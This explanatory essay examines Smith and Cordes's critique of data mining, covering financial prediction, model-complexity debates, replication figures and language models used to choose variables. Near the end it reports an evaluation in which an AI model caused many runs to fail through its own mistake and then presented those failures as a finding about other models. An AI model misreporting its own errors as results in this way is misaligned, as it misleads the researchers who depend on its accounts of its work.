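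Later data support momentum better than they support the main conclusion. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that Liu and Tsyvinski helped to write, follows digital currencies to September 2025. Coins that had recently done better than others continued to do better after 2020, which is a related form of momentum but not the same as a rise in bitcoin predicting another rise. However, the correlation between digital currencies and world share prices rose from 0.01 before 2020 to 0.39 afterwards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and possible explanations include monetary policy and the arrival of ordinary investors. A search for patterns can therefore also mislead when people take the absence of a significant result as a lasting fact, because a relationship missing from old data can appear in new data.

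### Trump's tweets

Smith's search of Donald Trump's tweets parodied research by bank analysts. JPMorgan analysts had linked tweets containing words such as "China" and "billion" to movements in interest rates, and Bank of America analysts had reported that shares did worse on days when Trump tweeted a lot. Smith's program matched random numbers and also found a word that seemed to predict temperatures in Moscow several days ahead.

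These results had passed cross-validation, in which an analyst repeats the holdout test, setting aside a different part of the data each time. With thousands of words to try, some will still pass by luck. Temperatures are also similar on neighbouring days, so setting aside scattered days is a weaker test, because the model was fitted to the days on either side of them.

The parody shows that the bank analysts needed better evidence than a correlation that passed such a test, but they could still have been right. Trump could impose tariffs on China, so traders had good reason to react when he wrote about them, but he had no influence over the weather in Moscow.

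### Funds run by AI

Investment funds are a harder test than published studies because their managers have to bet real money on future prices. The best known of the early AI funds is AIEQ, which opened in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson system to pick American shares. By August 2024 it had returned 68 percent, against 147 percent for the S&P 500. Smith and his co-author Wyatt reported in MarketWatch in September 2024 that all eight AI-run funds focused on the United States had trailed the index.

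AIEQ did beat the index in 2020. That doesn't show that the software had learned to cope with the pandemic, because a fund with no skill will also beat the market in some years.

Phantom patterns are only one possible reason for AIEQ's poor long-run record. The fund returned about 8 percent a year, compared with 14 percent for the index. AIEQ's annual fee of 0.75 percent accounts for roughly an eighth of that gap. Market concentration probably accounts for more. A few very large technology companies produced much of the index's gain in those years, so any fund that gave them less weight than the index did was likely to fall behind, however it chose its shares.

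Markets are also hard to beat because so many people are trying. If a pattern in share prices is real and easy to find, traders buy before the expected rise, and the price moves before anyone else can profit. A program could then find only real patterns and still earn no more than the market. An outsider would need the fund's predictions as well as its returns to tell whether competition or data mining was responsible. Predictions no better than chance from the first day would suggest phantom patterns, while early success that later faded would suggest competition.

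The record of the eight funds is weak evidence about whether human managers would have done better, because most funds run by people also trail the index over periods this long. If 85 percent of those funds do, eight picked at random would all trail it about 27 percent of the time.

### Can very complex models predict returns?

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou pose the most serious challenge to Smith and Cordes's view of financial prediction in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024). They argue that simple models severely understate how predictable share returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. In one test, they used 12,000 variables and only 12 months of data to predict the next month's return on the American stock market. A strategy that bought more shares when the forecast was good performed well on months that the model had not seen, although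 the usual advice about overfitting implies that such a model should be useless.

The model's 12,000 variables all came from 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices and the previous month's return. The researchers multiplied each predictor by a random number, added up the results, and took the sine and cosine of the total. Doing this 6,000 times produced the 12,000 variables, which are called random Fourier features. The model then used all of them, with the smallest coefficients that fitted the 12 months exactly. This method is quite different from the stepwise searches that Smith simulated.

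The paper provoked what Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, described as a swift backlash, with at least six papers challenging it. The most revealing is Nagel (2025), *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, which works out what the model actually does. With so many variables, its forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns. Each past month's weight depends on how similar its 15 predictors were to today's:

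similarity = exp(−γ²d² / 2)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of predictors, and γ is a constant that Kelly and colleagues set to 2. The similarity is 1 when the predictors are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one, and recent returns get the most weight. If shares have been rising, the model forecasts a rise, so despite its 12,000 variables it amounts to a simple momentum strategy. It also holds fewer shares when the predictors become more volatile, as they tend to before a recession, because all the past months then look less similar.

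Nagel then tested whether the model had learned from the data that momentum pays. He altered the historical returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A model that learned from its data should have reversed its bets, but this one kept following the trend and lost money. He also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that lacked most of the originals' predictive power but moved just as slowly and had the same swings in volatility. The strategy did almost as well as it had with the originals. Nagel concludes that it worked on the historical data by coincidence, because that kind of momentum strategy happened to have done well.

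Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared the model with an even simpler benchmark, the average of past returns. They found the double descent curve that machine learning researchers would expect, but the model's error never fell below that of the historical average. They also proved that this curve appears even if the predictors are worthless. As the model grows, noise harms its forecasts less, so someone watching the error fall could easily think the model was finding more signal. Kelly and colleagues had left out the constant term that would normally capture the average return. When Guo and colleagues added it, the forecasts followed the historical average, looking successful before 1975 and failing afterwards.

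Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the earlier critics' objections "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They answer at least one of these objections well. Kelly and colleagues had run the model many times with different draws because its features are random. Daniel Buncic found that larger models no longer have an advantage if the forecasts from all the draws are averaged first. Kelly and Malamud point out that an average of many small models is a large model, so Buncic's test doesn't compare simple models with complex ones.

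Both sides also agree that the number of variables is a poor measure of complexity. In Guo and colleagues' example, a ridge regression with 1,000 variables and a huge penalty effectively has one parameter, while an ordinary regression with 15 variables has 16. Smith and Cordes's warning about large numbers of variables needs the same qualification, because the danger depends on how freely a model can use the variables to fit past data.

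The critics have the better case on predicting the whole market from 12 months of data, mainly because of Nagel's experiment with reversed returns. The model avoided the disaster that the usual advice would lead us to expect, but it did so by using little of the information its 12,000 variables might have contained. Predicting which shares will do better than others is different because each month provides thousands of observations instead of one. Nagel finds some of the same momentum effect there, but accepts that even a short period might provide enough data for a complex model to learn something real.

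## Causal explanation, human judgement and the reviewers' objections

Most of the financial patterns failed on later data, but only after researchers had published them or investors had bet on them. Smith and Cordes want people to reject such patterns earlier, by asking what could cause them. As Cabrera explains in his review, they want a randomized trial wherever possible. Otherwise they recommend starting from a plausible theory and testing it on new data. If nobody can think of a plausible cause for a correlation, they treat it as a coincidence.

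### Trials, theories and fresh data

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who receives a treatment. The treated and untreated groups should then be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference in their later health must come from the treatment or from chance. If doctors chose instead, they might give the treatment to the sickest patients, and it would look harmful.

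Random assignment does not solve the problem of many comparisons. A trial that measures 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one effect that is significant at the 5 percent level, so researchers still need to name the main outcome in advance.

A trial also can't show whether a pattern is useful for prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings bad weather. If researchers pushed needles down at random, they wouldn't cause storms, yet the barometer is still useful for forecasting. Smith and Cordes accept shared causes of this kind, so a pattern can be meaningful in their sense and still fail a trial.

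They also accept that people can rely on a cause without knowing what it is. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some 70 years before pharmacologists explained in 1971 how it works. It relieved pain reliably throughout, because the cause existed whether or not anyone understood it.

Google's flu forecasts had the opposite problem. The pattern had an obvious cause, since people with flu do search for information about it. But the forecasts were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks after Google published its method, by nearly 100 percent on average, according to figures Conversable Economist quotes from Smith. The economist Tim Harford (2014), in *Big Data: Are we making a big mistake?*, argued that people who have no idea what is behind a correlation also have no idea what might break it. One explanation for the flu failure is that alarming news stories led healthy people to search too. Someone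 who relies on a pattern therefore needs more than a believable cause; they need to understand the cause well enough to notice when something else starts to interfere.

A theory chosen in advance helps mainly by removing bad candidates before the test. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 candidate variables were real, and only 1.6 percent of the significant findings were real. Suppose an expert first narrows the list, keeping 80 of the real candidates and 1 percent of the false ones. The same test would then find 64 real relations and about 50 false ones, so 56 percent of the findings would be real. If the expert instead kept 10 percent of the false candidates, only 11 percent of the findings would be real. So the remedy depends on how good people's judgement is, and the "debt" strategy shows that a believable story can accompany a useless pattern.

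### What the replication figures show

In his essay, Smith blames computer-assisted pattern seeking for undermining the credibility of science. Besides Ioannidis's medical studies, he cites two replication projects. The psychologist Brian Nosek's Reproducibility Project enlisted 270 researchers to repeat 97 studies from three leading psychology journals, and they confirmed 35. A similar project repeated 18 economics experiments from two leading journals and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11. Because the project covered only 18 experiments, the true rate for such experiments could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 83 percent.

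These figures are good evidence that readers shouldn't trust a single significant result, even from a leading journal, but they don't show how many of the original findings were false. If the psychology replications had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, 35 successes in 97 would imply that about 40 percent of the original effects were real. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, so the replication teams may have used samples that were too small. If their chance of detecting a real effect was 40 percent, the same 35 successes would imply that nearly 90 percent were real.

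The figures are weaker still as evidence against big data. The economics studies and many of the psychology studies were experiments, and experimenters usually begin with a hypothesis and collect a modest amount of data, which is close to what Smith and Cordes recommend. Some of the researchers may have looked through several outcomes and reported the one that worked, which is data mining on a small scale. Others may have been lucky, since journals prefer significant results. Geneticists who search the whole genome, by contrast, start with no hypothesis about which gene matters, yet their findings now replicate well.

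When Mind Matters News asked Smith in 2020 what might be done, he said that some journals now require authors to submit an analysis plan in advance and report any departures from it. But he thought that dishonest researchers could search the data first and submit the plan afterwards, and that many researchers believe their job is to find significant patterns and don't want limits on how they do it.

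Researchers can remove the first obstacle by filing the plan before the data exist. The obstacle remains for share prices and other public records, where people can't prove that they haven't already looked. A plan also needn't contain a theory. Someone could file one to test whether searches for Virgo track avocado prices next year. If the searches kept tracking the prices for several years, Smith and Cordes would have to start looking for a cause.

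### Cabrera's objections

Cabrera reviewed the book for the philosophy of science journal *Metascience* in 2021. He had already published an article on explanation and big data, and he agrees with Smith and Cordes's criticism of the enthusiasts. He "happily" recommends the book to anyone interested in what big data means for theories of knowledge. His objections are mostly to claims that Smith and Cordes don't defend.

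The reviewer's complaint that the book has too many examples, including seven pages on whether basketball players have a "hot hand", seems a matter of taste. But he also notes that the second chapter supports the theory-first method mainly with cases in which data mining failed and a theory succeeded. Hand-picked cases can't show how often either method fails. Smith and Cordes could reply that the cases only illustrate their argument, which rests on probability. Smith's simulations are better evidence than any of the stories, because he did not choose which searches would fail.

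Cabrera also points out that Smith and Cordes make causal knowledge essential to prediction without saying what causation is, a question philosophers still dispute. Nor do they explain how to tell a law from an accident. If every piece of copper so far has conducted electricity, we have good reason to expect the next piece to, but the fact that every coin in someone's pocket is silver is no reason to expect the next coin to be silver. Their claim that only causal patterns predict reliably also risks being circular. If a "causal" pattern just means one that will continue, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help us decide which patterns to trust.

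They could avoid this by using a definition that many statisticians use, in which one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. A pattern is then meaningful if one quantity causes the other or something else causes both. This definition includes the barometer, excludes the avocados and doesn't mention prediction. But it doesn't make plausibility easier to judge. Economists have proposed several causes for momentum in share prices, including slow reactions to news and investors copying one another, so a rule that accepts any believable cause would accept them all.

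Cabrera's most interesting objection is that Smith and Cordes assume predicting new data is better evidence than explaining old data. Several philosophers have questioned this assumption, and on some accounts a hypothesis gains support because it explains what people already know. For example, astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure in 1915, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory although the data were old.

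The best reply is that the age of the data matters less than whether anyone used them to choose the hypothesis. Einstein's theory had no adjustable number that he could set to match Mercury's orbit. A stepwise search chooses variables by how well they fit the data, and in Smith's simulations it fitted 100 observations perfectly even when every candidate was a nuisance variable. A fit that would have appeared whether or not the pattern was real is no evidence that the pattern is real. This is the kind of justification Cabrera wanted, but it supports a weaker rule than Smith and Cordes's. Old data that played no part in the search are as good a test as new data, unless the world has changed in the meantime.

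### Other responses

Other responses to the book were brief. Auerbach (2020), in *David Auerbach's Books of the Year 2020*, wrote that several of his nine choices in science and technology covered overcrowded subjects and were "notably superior" to their competitors, but he didn't discuss the book individually. Cabrera's review prompted *phantoms of Big Data* (Lachance and Schaffer, 2021), an exchange on an email list for digital humanities scholars, in which Schaffer answered "Never" when the list's editor asked when people would learn.

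Smith (2020) made much the same argument in a companion paper, *Data mining fool's gold*, in the *Journal of Information Technology*, which published two replies the next year. Hirschheim (2021), in the subtitle of *The attack on understanding*, blames both "big data and theory" for leading people astray, whereas Smith wants more theory. The AI pioneer Roger Schank wrote the other reply, *A comment on Gary Smith's "Data Mining Fool's Gold"* (Schank, 2021).

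Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes Conversable Economist, discussed the paper in 2020. He considered the common reply that some correlations do mean something. He answered that when the same procedure produced all the correlations, people who pick out the meaningful ones have stopped doing statistics and are deciding on other grounds what the answers are likely to be. He still thought searching big data was useful if people interpreted the results with care.

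Bayesian statisticians would disagree with Taylor about where statistics ends, because their methods allow for outside judgement in the starting odds. With thousands of variables, though, someone or something has to supply thousands of sensible odds.

### Algorithms that accepted absurd patterns

Smith thinks that only people can supply such judgement. In *Data mining fool's gold*, he writes that algorithms have "no effective way" of telling useful patterns from coincidences, and his August 2020 essay gives examples. One hiring algorithm rated visitors to a particular Japanese manga site as likely to be good programmers because many good programmers visited it. Another marked down applicants from all-women's colleges because very few of the company's engineers had attended one. A loan-assessment algorithm counted a charged phone as a sign of creditworthiness.

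Some of these patterns are less absurd than others. Someone who remembers to charge a phone may also remember to pay a bill, and a shared cause of that kind meets Smith and Cordes's own standard. The pattern with women's colleges probably wasn't a coincidence either. If the company had hired few women, it would have had few engineers from those colleges, and the pattern could easily appear again in fresh data. The mistake was to treat past hiring as a measure of ability.

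Smith also mentions an algorithm that could reportedly tell from a photograph whether someone was a criminal, with 89.5 percent accuracy. Alternet's *Algorithms associating appearance and criminality have a dark past* (2020) attributes the claim to the AI researchers Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. *The “Criminality From Face” Illusion* (2020) argues that such promising results are an illusion caused by inadequate experimental design. If the photographs of criminals come from the police and the others come from the web, for example, an algorithm can score well by detecting differences in clothing, lighting or image quality.

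Such an algorithm would pass a holdout test and a test on fresh photographs from the same two sources. Only someone who asked what was causing the difference would know to collect the photographs another way. The case therefore supports Smith and Cordes's emphasis on causes better than a coincidence would. Even if the 89.5 percent accuracy were genuine, the algorithm would be of little use to the police. If one person in 100 were a criminal and the algorithm were equally accurate for criminals and non-criminals, only about 8 percent of the people it flagged would be criminals.

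### Language models as judges of plausibility

The algorithms in Smith's examples had little information beyond the data, but large language models also learn from text in which people describe what things are and how they affect one another. Smith denies that computers understand what words mean, but researchers can still measure how well these models judge plausibility.

Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 only the names of the variables and the outcome, and asked it to score each variable's importance from 0 to 1, such as that of blood pressure for predicting heart failure. They then fitted ordinary statistical models to the variables with the highest scores. GPT-4's choices did about as well as those of the lasso and other methods that used the data. GPT-4 also chose well on datasets released after its training data ended, so memorised results alone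 don't explain its performance. A much smaller model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, did little better than chance on one of these newer datasets.

So GPT-4 could do much the same job as the expert who reads through a list of candidates, but it could also go badly wrong. In *LLM-Lasso*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025) replaced the names of the 800 most relevant genes in a 1,592-gene cancer dataset with random strings. The newer GPT-4o produced made-up reasons for its scores, much as people invent theories for patterns they have already found. Choosing genes by these scores alone worked noticeably worse than choosing at random.

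Zhang and colleagues' solution was to let the data decide how much the scores should count. The ordinary lasso penalises every coefficient at the same rate, whereas LLM-Lasso gives each variable its own penalty and minimises:

squared errors + λ × Σ vⱼ<sup>η</sup> |βⱼ|

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j, and vⱼ is the model's score for it, which is low if the model rates the variable as important. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and η sets the influence of the scores. If η is 0, the method becomes the ordinary lasso. The researchers chose η by cross-validation. The method predicted better than the lasso on real gene data and about as well as the lasso when the names were random strings.

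Zhang and colleagues said their method, LLM-Lasso, could never do worse than the lasso, but Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, found that it could. They simulated 1,000 candidate variables, of which 20 mattered, with as few as 100 observations. This is close to the hardest case in Smith's simulations. When the scores were poor, LLM-Lasso's errors in estimating coefficients were up to 1.64 times the lasso's, because cross-validation is unreliable with so little data.

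Skinner and colleagues instead used the scores to set the prior probability that each variable mattered, and gave a 50 percent prior probability to the scores being worthless. Random scores then did almost no harm, while good ones cut the estimation error to about a quarter. They generated these scores artificially, so the simulation measures how much good judgement helps but doesn't show that a language model has it. But they also used real model scores on hospital data about kidney injury, and these improved predictions.

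Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, tested how much variable names help a language model choose variables. When a model with 7 billion parameters saw the real names, predictions of numerical outcomes based on its choices explained 56 percent of the variation on average. With anonymous labels, the figure was 36 percent. On house price data, shuffling the names among the variables reduced it from 89 to 54 percent. Conventional methods still did better overall, even when they chose equally few variables, because they could examine how each variable was related to the outcome. A model with 70 billion parameters came closer to them. Both models are well behind the current leaders, and no dataset had more than 100 variables, so the study doesn't show how a leading model would do in the wide searches that worry Smith and Cordes.

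### Judging results and learning new rules

Choosing sensible variables in advance is easier than judging a surprising result afterwards. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on this by giving them its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. The pattern was real, but Astra missed the obvious cause, its own mistake, and presented the failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

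Newer models did not solve the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks they relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. This is good evidence for Smith's advice to keep people involved. But the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged about 82 percent when graded against that standard, which is hard to reconcile with his stronger claim that computers have no common sense.

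Smith also wrote in his essay that computers could beat the best humans at chess and Go but would lose to an amateur if the rules changed at the last minute. That was reasonable for programs built to play one game. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, is a more demanding test because players get no instructions and must work out the rules themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported at launch that people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1 percent. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

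MindStudio explains that this score came from a favourable setup, in which an adapter preserved the model's reasoning between steps. On the standard setup, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Even the lower score shows that Smith's remark no longer applies to the leading models. However, it is easier to learn from mistakes in games than in investing, because a player who guesses the wrong rule can find out on the next move. Someone who trusts a phantom pattern in share prices may not discover the mistake for years.
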